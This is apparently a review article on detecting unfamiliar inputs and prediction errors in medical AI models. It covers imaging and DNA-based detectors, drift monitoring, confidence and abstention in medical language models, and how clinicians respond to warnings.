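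At its best setting, the system flagged 95% of side views and no front views, for an accuracy of 97.5%. A simple comparison of brightness levels was 73.5% accurate. When the team trained the network on side views instead, the best accuracy was 92.5%. The best accuracies are probably optimistic, because Karimi and colleagues tried five settings each way and appear to have chosen the best ones using the same images on which they measured accuracy. With the network trained on front views, the worst of the five settings gave an accuracy of 82.5%.

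### Diseases that the model has no label for

Ye and colleagues tested CHILD, their method for asking physicians about borderline cases, on four image collections, all of which are near-OOD tests. Two contain skin photographs and two contain microscope slides of tissue. In one of the skin tests, the model had learned 40 diseases and the unfamiliar images showed 158 others.

Of the eight earlier detectors in the comparison, the best had an average FPR95 of 72.63% and an AUROC of 75.53%. With physician feedback on 5% of the images, these improved to 60.26% and 81.85%. The paper doesn't define FPR95, but its scores are high for familiar images, and it builds on a detector from *OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). *OODD* defines FPR95 as above, with familiar images as the positive class. By that definition, the best earlier detector accepted nearly three in four unfamiliar images, and even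 with physician feedback the system accepted about three in five.

The averages also hide where the improvement came from. This table compares CHILD with whichever earlier detector did best on each collection:

| Collection | FPR95, best earlier detector | FPR95, with physician feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 4 familiar types | 69.8% | 67.7% |
| Skin diseases, 40 familiar types | 75.7% | 73.7% |
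| Bowel tissue slides | 51.3% | 22.4% |
| Breast tissue slides | 78.1% | 77.2% |

Feedback made a large difference on the bowel slides and very little on the other three collections. This may be because many bowel slides look alike, so a physician's answer about one helps with many later ones. On the collection with four types of skin lesion, feedback helped the detector that Ye and colleagues chose, taking it from 85.4% to 67.7%, but another detector had already reached 69.8% without feedback.

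An AUROC of 82% and an FPR95 of 60% describe the same detector, although the AUROC may sound more respectable. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all familiar patients. A hospital that can tolerate only a few false warnings has to set its threshold at one end of that range, where near-OOD detectors are weakest.

The gap between near and far OOD also appears outside medicine. Yang and colleagues tested their detector on a network trained on 100 categories of everyday pictures. The detector failed to flag 25% of far-OOD images and 57% of near-OOD ones.

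### Three-dimensional scans

Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, found that no detector of the time was good enough for three-dimensional scans. They built 13 tests around two models, one that outlines small growths in the lung on CT and one that outlines a tumour of the hearing nerve on MRI. The unfamiliar scans came from other scanners, showed other body parts or other patients, or contained artificial damage.

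The best of six published detectors had an average FPR95 of 31%. The team then tried something much simpler. They counted how many points in each scan had each level of brightness, and compared the counts with those from the training scans. This brought the average down to 25%. (Brightness had been a poor guide to the view in chest X-rays, so its success here depends on the kinds of change in the tests.)

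Results varied widely from test to test. The brightness method caught every head scan sent to the lung model, but even the best detector missed 73% of lung scans from different scanners. These scans needed a warning because the overlap between the model's outlines and the radiologists' fell from 0.50 to 0.18, where 1 is a perfect match. Several detectors caught every MRI scan from a different scanner, although the model still worked nearly as well on those.

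Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan's lung-tumour detector did much better than these, though on different scans. Its FPR95 is shown below with those of two general methods. The Mahalanobis detector used the same features as the lung-tumour detector, but without any examples of unfamiliar scans.

| Unfamiliar scans | Trained detector | Mahalanobis distance | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clot in the lung (near) | 15.2% | 45.1% | 39.9% |
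| Chest scans of patients without COVID-19 (near) | 25.5% | 58.5% | 43.0% |
| Kidney cancer (far) | 0.1% | 3.1% | 17.5% |
| Healthy pancreas (far) | 0.0% | 2.8% | 30.0% |

All three methods did better on the far-OOD scans. The Mahalanobis detector misses about 3% of abdominal scans but about half of the chest scans that show something other than lung cancer, so a developer who tested it only on abdominal scans would underestimate how many unfamiliar inputs it misses.

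### Tumours identified from DNA

Detectors can also work on data other than images. Alom and colleagues trained a network to recognise 65 classes of sarcoma, a group of tumours of bone and soft tissue, from chemical marks on the tumours' DNA. They compared five detectors on brain tumours that the network had never seen. The best detector finds the main direction in which each class's features point, and flags a sample whose features don't align with any of these directions. Its AUROC was 0.976, compared with 0.974 for a nearest-neighbour detector. When they reversed the roles and made sarcomas the unfamiliar group, the best detector's AUROC was 0.957.

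The paper reports two different AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.910 in its table and 0.607 in its text. It also reports an FPR95 of 6.9% for the best detector, but seems to define FPR95 the opposite way from the other studies. Several of its FPR95 values correspond to whole numbers of familiar test samples, such as 10 out of 129 for nearest neighbours, so the measure is probably the share of familiar tumours that a detector would flag by mistake if it caught 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

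A detector could also succeed here by picking up differences between chips rather than between tumours, because the laboratories had used one type of chip for the brain tumours and a newer type for the sarcomas. Two results suggest that chip differences don't fully explain the detector's success. Six tumour classes occur in both collections, and samples of these classes from the brain collection got low scores, as familiar classes should. The detector also did well on the 33 clinical samples that a model in hospital use had failed to label accurately. It separated them from familiar sarcomas with an AUROC of 0.973 on the chip used for the sarcoma training data and 0.980 on a later version, though only six samples came from the later version.

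For 14 of the 33 samples, the network's confidence was above 0.9, the threshold for clinical use. A laboratory that relied on confidence alone would have accepted those 14 labels.

### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that results like these stem more from what detectors measure than from poor tuning. A hospital wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution from the training data. Feature-based detectors instead measure how far the input's features lie from the training features, while detectors that use the model's probabilities or logits measure how uncertain the model's prediction is. Either measurement can be normal for an unfamiliar input or abnormal for a familiar one.

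In the paper's simplest example, the network was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it gave dogs much the same features as cats. It was right about 95% of the time on its own three categories, yet the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of only 0.537. A detector for a skin model could similarly miss an unlisted rash if the rash shares the features that distinguish the listed diseases.

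To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, the team took networks trained on a thousand categories of everyday photographs and collected their features for both familiar and unfamiliar images. They then trained a simple classifier, which they call an oracle, to tell the two groups apart, and tested it on images it hadn't seen. The oracle has an advantage over any real detector because it is trained on labelled examples of the same kind of unfamiliar images it is tested on. If even the oracle fails, the team reasons, the features don't contain the necessary information and no detector that uses them can succeed.

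The oracle failed on some of the harder images. Even with the largest network, trained on an internet-scale collection of images, its AUROC was more than five points below perfect. Ordinary detectors did worse. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average when it used only the most useful directions in the features, but nobody could choose those directions in advance.

A more flexible classifier might do better than the oracle, which *Answer the Wrong Questions* treats as an upper limit. The oracle is a linear classifier, so it can only divide the features with a flat boundary. On lung scans, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan found that a linear classifier accepted 28% of the scans with blood clots, while their decision trees accepted 15% using the same features and training examples. Some of the error that the paper calls irreducible may therefore be reducible. This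 doesn't help ordinary detectors, though, because the decision trees also needed examples of unfamiliar scans.

The paper shows that detectors that use the model's output can fail in both directions. They could barely tell unfamiliar photographs from familiar ones that contained several objects (AUROC of about 0.6), because the network was unsure which object to name. The network was also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which it had no label for, as about familiar pictures, so the detectors did no better than chance on the stripes. Over 14 networks, the average FPR95 of these detectors was above 60%.

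The experiments used everyday photographs and some text, so they don't show how often the problem arises in medicine. But the medical results look similar. The detectors that Ye and colleagues tested had average FPR95s between 60% and 82% for unlisted diseases, and the 14 confidently labelled tumours are a clinical example of the same problem as the stripes. The argument also fits the good results on far OOD, because a network's features for a kidney scan will usually differ from its features for a lung scan, even though nobody trained it to tell them apart. Developers can't rely on this side effect of training to detect the next unfamiliar disease.

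### Detectors for known failures

A hospital may not need a detector for every kind of unfamiliar input. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan call theirs a "targeted safety filter" and argue that many failures, such as misdirected scans, are predictable enough for developers to collect a few examples of each.

*Answer the Wrong Questions* describes adding a label for "anything else" as the most natural fix, as long as the training examples for that label resemble what will arrive later. The team tested this with a network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra label. The network correctly gave that label to bottles and cans, but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

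So the two sides disagree mainly about how well a hospital can predict what will go wrong, and how far a detector's training carries over to failures nobody predicted. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan measured this carryover by varying the scans used to train their detector. When they trained it on scans with blood clots, it accepted 15.2% of new ones. When they averaged several versions, each trained on a different type of unfamiliar scan, it accepted 19.9%. When they trained it without any blood-clot scans, it accepted 25.7%. For patients without COVID-19, the corresponding figures were 25.5%, 32.7% and 43.2%.

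Having the right examples clearly helps, but even without them the detector beat the Mahalanobis distance, which accepted 45.1% and 58.5% of these scans. On the two patient groups excluded entirely from training, the averaged version accepted 25.9% of COVID-19 scans and 9.8% of breast cancer scans. The Mahalanobis distance did just as well on breast cancer, but it accepted 95.9% of the COVID-19 scans, which is no better than guessing. The COVID-19 test slightly favors the trained detector, because its training examples included patients without COVID-19 from the same imaging project.

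When the tumour model had outlined only a small area, up to about 4 cubic centimetres, the averaged version of the detector missed 69% of the scans with blood clots. The version trained on blood clots missed 6%, but a hospital would need to have foreseen blood clots to train it that way.

The other weakness was false warnings. CT scanners have different settings for turning raw measurements into an image, some of which produce smoother images. When the team left one group of settings out of the training data, the detector flagged about 43% of the lung cancer scans made with them, even though these showed the disease the tumour model was built for. The team suspects that other differences between the scans contributed, and leaving out a scanner manufacturer instead caused far fewer false warnings. Still, a hospital that changed its settings could start getting many warnings about ordinary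 patients.

### How many warnings would be right?

Benchmarks often contain similar numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but most inputs in a hospital will usually be familiar. If a detector's error rates stay the same, a larger share of its warnings will therefore be false alarms in the hospital than on the benchmark.

Suppose a department takes 1,000 scans, 20 of which are unfamiliar. Its detector has an FPR95 of 60.26%, the average that Ye and colleagues achieved with physician feedback, which means it accepts that share of unfamiliar scans when its threshold is set to pass 95% of familiar ones. The detector therefore misses about 12 of the 20 unfamiliar scans and catches about 8. It also flags 5% of the 980 familiar scans, which gives 49 false warnings. About one in seven of the 57 warnings is correct.

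In general, if a share π of inputs is unfamiliar and F is the FPR95, the share of warnings that are right is

π(1 − F) / [π(1 − F) + 0.05(1 − π)]

The table applies this to some of the detectors above, with the same 20 unfamiliar scans in 1,000:

| Detector | FPR95 | Caught | Missed | False warnings | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier detector in the CHILD tests | 72.63% | 5 | 15 | 49 | 10% |
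| CHILD, with physician feedback | 60.26% | 8 | 12 | 49 | 14% |
| Lung detector, trained on blood clots | 15.2% | 17 | 3 | 49 | 26% |
| A perfect score on the benchmark | 0% | 20 | 0 | 49 | 29% |

Even in the last row, most warnings are false. The 49 false warnings result from setting the threshold to pass 95% of familiar scans, so a better FPR95 would not reduce them. Only a looser threshold would, and it would miss more unfamiliar scans. In addition to its warnings, the CHILD system would send a physician up to 50 questions over the same 1,000 scans.

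The absence of a warning isn't very informative either, and it doesn't prove that a scan is of a familiar kind. With the CHILD figures, 943 scans get no warning, and 12 of those (1.3%) are unfamiliar, compared with 2% of all scans before the detector ran.

The 2% is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. If a clinic began to see many patients with diseases the model has no label for, so that 200 of 1,000 scans were unfamiliar, the same detector would catch about 79 of them, miss about 121, and give 40 false warnings. About two in three warnings would then be right.

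## Does an unfamiliar input mean a wrong prediction?

A model's prediction for an unfamiliar input is often correct, and a model can also make errors on familiar inputs. Even a detector that recognised every unfamiliar input would therefore give some needless warnings and miss some errors.

The Swiss mammography study includes right and wrong predictions for both familiar and unfamiliar images. The counts below, for the 130 women with cancer, are calculated from Blum and colleagues' percentages. In the table, Philips images count as unfamiliar because the program's training images came mostly from other manufacturers.

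| | Program flagged the cancer | Program missed the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar image** (Siemens or GE) | 86 women: no warning, and no need for one | 9 women: no warning, although the program was wrong |
| **Unfamiliar image** (Philips) | 23 women: a needless warning | 12 women: a useful warning |

A rule that warned about every Philips image would cover 12 of the 21 cancers the program missed. It would also warn about 23 cancers the program flagged correctly, which might lead a radiologist to doubt those results. The other nine missed cancers would get no warning, and a radiologist could take that as reassurance. A better OOD detector wouldn't fix either problem, because the rule already identifies the manufacturer perfectly.

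The number of needless warnings depends on why the inputs are unfamiliar. A warning is always useful if the model has no label for the patient's disease. If the scanner is new, the model may work nearly as well as before, as it did on the MRI scans in Vasiliuk and colleagues' tests. Most warnings are needless in that case.

### Predicting errors directly

A hospital that mainly wants to avoid errors could try to predict them directly, which is called failure detection. A failure detector gives each prediction a confidence score and flags those with the lowest scores, whatever the cause. It can use the same formula as an OOD detector, such as the top softmax probability. But researchers judge an OOD detector by how well it separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and a failure detector by how well it separates right predictions from wrong ones. Retraining the model changes which predictions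 are wrong but not which inputs are unfamiliar, because that depends only on the data.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should judge safety monitors by whether they catch the model's errors. It calls an input "out of model scope" if the model gets it wrong, which avoids having to decide where unfamiliarity begins. In one example, a network classified 94% of ordinary photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 80%, then 55%, then 38% as the photographs were made brighter. It isn't clear at which step the photographs become out-of-distribution, but anyone with the labels can check which predictions are wrong.

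The team then simulated a perfect OOD detector in 54 tests with everyday pictures. When the unfamiliar pictures showed new categories, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in over half of the tests, because the network also made mistakes on familiar pictures. It missed more when the unfamiliar pictures were blurred, brightened or otherwise altered versions of familiar ones, and many of its warnings were then about correct predictions.

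A perfect detector could miss far more than 7% of errors in a hospital, where unfamiliar inputs are usually rarer. Suppose a share π of inputs is unfamiliar, and the model is wrong on a share e_U of the unfamiliar inputs and e_F of the familiar ones. A perfect OOD detector then catches this share of all errors:

πe_U / [πe_U + (1 − π)e_F]

If a model is wrong on 6% of familiar scans and on every unfamiliar one, the share of its errors that a detector catches depends on how many scans are unfamiliar. When half are unfamiliar, a detector that flags exactly those scans catches 94% of the errors. When only 20 in 1,000 are unfamiliar, it catches those 20 errors and misses about 59 on familiar scans, so it catches about a quarter of all errors.

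Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) made a similar argument in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They pointed out that researchers in four fields all claimed to detect a classifier's failures, but each field used its own tests and often left out the others' methods. They proposed a common measure, the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). To compute it, researchers rank predictions from most to least confident, work out the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and average these rates.

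Suppose a model makes four predictions and one is wrong. If the wrong one has the lowest confidence, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the AURC is about 0.06. If it has the highest confidence, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.52. Lower is better, and a model that makes fewer mistakes also tends to get a lower AURC, so a method can't score well just by making the model worse in ways that are easy to detect.

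Jaeger and colleagues compared the methods on many kinds of shift and found that none beat the top probability on all of them. Methods from OOD research did best mainly on far-OOD images. On tissue slides from a hospital outside the training data, the Mahalanobis distance had an AURC (lower is better) of 0.095, compared with 0.063 for the top probability on the same type of network.

Rounding can make the top probability look worse at separating right from wrong predictions than it is. At ordinary computer precision, many very high probabilities round to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. On one collection of everyday pictures, higher precision raised the AUROC for this task from 0.86 to 0.95.

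#### Later tests

Other studies mostly support this view. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared confidence scores on a wide range of medical images and found that no advanced score consistently beat the top probability. Scores that had done better at OOD detection in earlier work weren't necessarily better at finding errors on in-distribution images. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) likewise found that scores designed for OOD detection did poorly at choosing which predictions to keep.

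The same distinction applies to models that outline organs or tumours. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* that every scan from a new hospital is technically OOD, but the model may fail on only some of them. In their tests on five collections of 3D scans, the best sign of a bad outline was that several copies of the model disagreed about where it should go.

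A detector that is better at spotting OOD images can be worse at spotting wrong predictions. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found this with fetal ultrasound in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*. Their clinical model identified whether an image showed the abdomen, brain, thigh bone or chest. They built detectors on this model and on three others trained to identify the scanner, the type of image or the mother's weight group, and tried eight ways of scoring uncertainty with each.

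Detectors built on the scanner model were best at recognising images from two outside collections, one of them from African clinics with less advanced scanners. But when the team used the detectors' scores to decide which predictions to withhold, detectors built on the clinical model generally left fewer errors among the remaining predictions. This makes sense, because a scanner model learns about texture and noise, which help show where an image came from but not whether the clinical model will mistake one body part for another. The team recommends choosing a detector for drift monitoring by how well it recognises OOD images, and a detector for referring uncertain cases to clinicians by how well it withholds wrong predictions.

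Another way to look for errors is to alter an image slightly and see whether the prediction changes. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tests this with six mild changes, including a small rotation and some blur. In every family of models, the resulting score was worse than the top probability at finding errors on unaltered test images, even though it requires running the model several more times.

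They explain this result by the margin, the gap between the two largest logits. A change to the image can flip the label only if it moves the logits by a distance of at least the margin divided by √2. With logits of 6, 1 and 0, the margin is 5, so the logits must move by at least about 3.5. Labels therefore flip mainly when the margin is small, and the margin can already be calculated from the model's output. Checking for flips did help when the model's confidence was misleading, for example on everyday pictures with added noise. On one collection of retinal scans, however, many wrong predictions stayed the same when the images were changed.

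Unfamiliarity can still point to errors in extreme cases. *Toward Clinically Useful AI* describes a test of the GRACE score, which estimates the risk of death after a heart attack. The researchers built a second risk model from the same data and ranked patients by how much the two models disagreed. For the 1% of patients with the most disagreement, GRACE did little better than random guessing. The researchers concluded that the original data contained too few patients like these. A warning for that 1% would be well justified but would miss errors among the other 99%.

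Guérin and colleagues' point still needed repeating in 2026, when *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a paper on landing aircraft by camera, described OOD detection as at best a rough substitute for detecting errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* makes a separate criticism, that many detectors don't measure unfamiliarity properly.

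### Finding errors in chest X-rays

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested failure detection across three sites in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026). They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They then tested both on 21,834 other X-rays from the same hospital, 720 from Stanford Hospital in California and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network checked each X-ray for up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, which gave 303,768 yes-or-no decisions per network.

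Each comparison covered the same findings at both sites. The convolutional network's average AUROC fell from 0.857 at the training hospital to 0.824 at Stanford, but rose from 0.829 at the training hospital to 0.893 in Hanoi. Better labels may explain the rise, because five radiologists had agreed on each label in Hanoi, while software had extracted the training hospital's labels from written reports.

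The network also made many errors on familiar X-rays. At the training hospital, 64% of the findings it flagged were wrong according to the labels, although some of those labels were probably wrong. In Hanoi, 57% of the flagged findings were wrong. An OOD detector that could perfectly tell which hospital an X-ray came from would have warned about every X-ray from Hanoi and none from the training hospital.

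#### The decision margin

The best single signal of an error was usually the decision margin, which measures how far the network's probability p lies from the threshold t for that finding:

m = ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln[t / (1 − t)]

The network flags a finding if the margin m is positive. With a threshold of 0.2, a probability of 0.25 gives a margin of about 0.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 1.4. The network flags both, but the first is much closer to the threshold and should be wrong more often. An unflagged finding with a margin just below zero may be a miss.

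For flagged findings, the size of the margin distinguished correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69, depending on the site and network. For unflagged findings, the AUROC was higher, at 0.70 to 0.84. Many missed findings had strong evidence that fell just short of the threshold.

An AUROC of 0.69 is useful but far from enough to make the flags reliable. If the Hanoi hospitals kept only the half of the convolutional network's flags with the largest margins, the share of wrong flags would fall from 57% to 42%, but they would also lose about 168 of the 504 correct flags.

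The margin also depends on a threshold that may not suit the new hospital. At Stanford, the convolutional network caught only 1 of 121 cases of fluid in the lung tissue with the threshold from the training hospital, even though its AUROC for this finding was 0.83. Adjusting the threshold on local cases would change the predictions, which a warning does not do.

#### What saliency maps added

A saliency map is a heatmap showing which parts of an image contributed most to a prediction. Developers often display one beside the prediction, hoping a clinician will notice if the model relied on the wrong area. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether software could use the maps to find errors. They divided the share of the heat inside the chest by the share of the image the chest occupies. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heat, the ratio is 1.5.

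The convolutional network's maps were about equally concentrated on the chest whether its predictions were right or wrong, with medians between 1.55 and 1.67. The team added this measure to an error detector that already used the margin and a comparison of the predictions for each X-ray and its mirror image. For flagged findings, the detector's AUROC changed by +0.002 at the training hospital, −0.009 at Stanford and −0.023 in Hanoi. The results for both networks ruled out a gain of more than about 0.011 at any site.

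The measure did harm in Hanoi because its relation to errors had reversed. At the training hospital, among predictions with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often, so the detector learned to rate them as less reliable. In Hanoi, such predictions were wrong less often. When the team refitted the detector on labelled cases from Hanoi, the measure still didn't clearly help with flagged findings.

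The convolutional network's heatmap shows the same evidence that produces its prediction. Before the software removes negative values, the map's values add up to the network's score for that finding, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. A confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, which usually lies inside the chest, as it does when the finding is real.

The study measured only one property of the heatmaps and did not include radiologists as users. A radiologist might notice something in a heatmap that this measure misses, but a heatmap centred on the chest is weak evidence that the prediction is right.

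### The arrival of COVID-19

A change in a hospital's whole stream of inputs doesn't always change the model's measured performance either. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from 2016 to 2020 from a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A network checked each X-ray for 14 findings.

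To detect drift, the team compared 500 X-rays from one period with 500 from a later period. A statistical test estimated how likely the difference would be if both groups came from the same distribution. The test used a compressed description of each image and the network's 14 outputs, so no one had to supply the correct diagnoses.

The test detected the change, with a delay, after COVID-19 arrived in March 2020. The network's average AUROC stayed roughly flat, so a hospital that tracked only this number would have seen no sign of a new disease.

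The flat AUROC doesn't prove that the network handled COVID-19 patients well. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUROC measured only whether the network could still detect conditions like pneumonia or fluid around the lungs. Averaging over all the findings can also hide a change in one of them. When the team artificially changed the mix of patients from different hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, but scores for some individual findings moved more.

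A drift alarm also doesn't prove that predictions have become worse. Kore and colleagues see it mainly as a reason to test the model again, especially where correct diagnoses arrive late or are expensive to obtain. It can also show that an existing test is out of date. Suppose a model is right for 92% of men and 75% of women, and a hospital checks it each month on 90 men and 10 women, getting a result of about 90%. If the hospital's patients become 90% women, the model's true accuracy will fall to about 77%, but the monthly check will still give about 90% until someone changes the sample.

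The drift test was much more sensitive to some changes than others. In experiments with 4,000 X-rays per group, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected a shift towards patients over 65 only at 30%. It detected a shift towards men only at 40%, and never detected that shift with 500 X-rays per group. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, and the change could affect many patients in that time.

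### Language models and medical questions

This framework is hard to apply to general language models. Most developers of leading models disclose little about their training data, so a hospital can't measure how far a question lies from the data. The data are also so broad that it's hard to say what falls outside them. Even if they include something about a very rare disease, the model may not have learned enough to answer a question about it.

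Recent studies mostly examine how confident the model is in its answer, or whether the question contains enough information to answer. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 ways of estimating confidence. Some use the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, some check whether its answers agree when the same question is repeated, and some prompt the model to state its confidence.

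*Calibrated?* (2026), which studies how mentions of a patient's religion or sexual orientation affect medical answers, estimates a model's confidence by asking it each four-option question ten times. It measures the spread of the answers with entropy, scaled so that an even split over the four options gives 1, and defines confidence as 1 minus this entropy. If the model picks one option seven times and another three times, the scaled entropy is 0.44 and the confidence is 0.56. If the model picks the same wrong option all ten times, its confidence is 1.

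Ren and colleagues gave models increasing amounts of information about each patient, from a single sentence or exchange up to the full case. A patient who reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever could have appendicitis, but diarrhoea and sick family members would make a stomach infection more likely. Before the patient mentions those, appendicitis fits the whole description, so a model may be very confident even though it has too little information. Appendicitis is common and the description is ordinary, so there would be no reason for an OOD detector to warn.

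The 27 methods performed inconsistently. Some that asked the model for its confidence did well on two collections of consultations but much worse on cases from medical licensing exams. Ren and colleagues' own method, MedConf, looks up the usual symptoms of the suggested disease and checks whether the patient has reported, denied or not mentioned each one. On one collection, its AUROC for separating right from wrong diagnoses was 0.129 higher than the average of the other methods.

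Other studies test whether models decline to answer when they should. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used a language model to remove key details from multiple-choice exam questions, and added an option to abstain. Human annotators judged that abstaining was right for 78% of a sample of these questions. The tested model abstained on only 13% of the questions where the annotators thought it should. The published percentages fit a sample of 49 questions, with 5 correct abstentions out of 38, so its true abstention rate on such questions could plausibly be from about 5% to 28%.

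They also measured uncertainty with a conformal method, which keeps enough answer options to include the correct one at least 90% of the time. Keeping more options means more uncertainty. Adding the option to abstain increased the number of options kept more than removing key details from the question did. Part of that increase may come from having one more option to keep, but the small effect of removing details is worrying because those details were usually essential.

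Newer models have done much better when the instructions point out the option to abstain. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested models on 100 exam questions under two conditions, removing either the correct answer or necessary information. The models were instructed to abstain if that was the most appropriate response. GPT-5.5 correctly abstained on 88 questions in one condition and 83 in the other, and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 94 and 85. A clinician typing an incomplete question into a chatbot may not include that instruction.

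Models may also fail to abstain when they assess someone else's answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians and language models rated answers to clinical questions and could abstain if they weren't sure. The physicians abstained more often as the questions got harder, while the two models whose ratings were closest to the physicians' never abstained. A hospital using either model to check answers could not use abstentions to decide which ratings to send to a physician. But more frequent abstention would help only if the models abstained mainly on ratings they were likely to get wrong, which the study did not measure.

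## What do clinicians do when a warning appears beside the prediction?

No published trial seems to have shown clinicians warnings from a working OOD detector and measured whether their decisions improved. In the closest experiments with physicians, the warnings were about unfamiliar inputs that researchers had picked by hand. Other experiments showed members of the public scores from real detectors, but participants only reported how much they trusted the predictions and whether they would act on them.

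Clinicians often follow wrong advice, which is the problem warnings need to solve. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists classified 24 cases alone and then again with AI advice. Their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points when the advice was right and fell by about 7 when it was wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians diagnosing autism were right 62.5% of the time with correct advice and 40.0% with incorrect advice.

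A warning can also lead people to reject a correct prediction, as it might have done for most of the cancers on Philips images in the Swiss mammography study. A useful warning has to make people reject more wrong predictions without making them reject too many right ones.

### Which physicians wanted the warning

*Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare* (Radensky, Burson and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 4 radiologists and 4 other physicians as they checked 26 chest X-rays for pneumonia. Each X-ray came with a model's prediction and its confidence, and with a heatmap if the prediction was pneumonia. Some also came with an alert that the confidence was very high or very low, the heatmap was odd, or the input was unfamiliar.

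The team created the unfamiliar-input alerts itself, without a detector. It chose X-rays that looked like children's and had large black borders, then added a short phrase and a red box. These X-rays came from the same collection as the model's training data, so a real detector might not have flagged them. The team also altered one result to get enough incorrect predictions, presenting a correct prediction at 73% confidence as an incorrect one at 60%.

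All four non-radiologists wanted the unfamiliar-input alert in a future system, and three of them thought it had improved how they used the AI. Only one of the four radiologists agreed on either point. Radensky and colleagues suggest that non-radiologists rely more on the AI and so gain more from knowing when it is weak. That is plausible, but with only four people in each group, a couple of different participants could have changed the results.

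Four participants said the alert led them to disregard the AI's suggestion. Others found it unhelpful, and one called it "more of a nuisance than anything". Another said they already got everything they needed from the confidence figure. But that figure can't replace the alert, because confidence doesn't always fall on unfamiliar inputs. The sarcoma model, for example, confidently labelled 14 unfamiliar tumours.

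Some radiologists do feel the lack of such a signal. One interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) complained that the software always gives an answer and never indicates that it cannot determine one.

### What happened to radiologists' accuracy

Radensky and colleagues followed the interviews with an experiment on 33 radiologists, but they tested only the high- and low-confidence alerts, which the interviewed radiologists had liked best. The other alerts seemed to need a lot of redesign. The experiment therefore didn't test how the unfamiliar-input alert affects accuracy, and its negative result doesn't cover that alert.

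Each radiologist read two sets of nine X-rays, one with alerts and one without. They first rated their suspicion of pneumonia on a seven-point scale, then saw the AI's suggestion and rated it again. Each set included two predictions with very high confidence (96% and 99%) and two with very low confidence (51% and 56%). One prediction in each pair was wrong. The team measured how far the second rating moved towards the right answer.

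The alerts made no significant difference, whether confidence was high or low and whether the AI was right or wrong. The radiologists didn't clearly prefer the version with alerts either.

Radensky and colleagues give three possible reasons. A figure of 51% or 99% is already striking, so an alert that points it out adds little. The alerts were shorter than in the interviews, and perhaps too subtle. The X-rays were probably easy, because the team had kept only those on which five experts agreed.

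The last reason seems especially important. On average, the radiologists' first answers were right for seven of the eight X-rays with unusually high or low confidence. The 33 radiologists saw 132 alerts, so if their errors were spread evenly, only about 16 alerts appeared where the first answer was wrong. An alert could still have stopped someone from switching to a wrong answer, but people who are sure of an easy case have little reason to switch. The experiment provides little evidence about difficult X-rays, where radiologists would have more use for the AI and its mistakes could do more harm.

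### Scores from a real detector

Park and colleagues did use real detectors. They were mainly interested in health apps for home use, so they recruited 192 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants saw simulated results from the skin, lung-sound and Parkinson's models, with and without a "confidence score" from 0 to 100.

The score came from the OOD detectors, which the team had set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Accepted inputs scored between 90 and 100, and rejected inputs scored below 90. Each person judged 24 results, half of them shown with a score, and said how much they trusted each result and whether they would base a medical decision on it.

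People trusted a result more when its score was high and less when it was low. The team reports the size of these effects as a correlation, where about 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. The effect on trust was 0.39 overall, and it was larger for familiar inputs (0.48) than for unfamiliar ones (0.32). The score had less effect on people's stated willingness to make a medical decision based on the result (0.18).

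Neither question had a right answer. Park and colleagues conclude that the score made people more willing to make "a right medical decision", but they didn't measure whether anyone's decision was right. The participants also knew that the data weren't their own and that their answers had no consequences.

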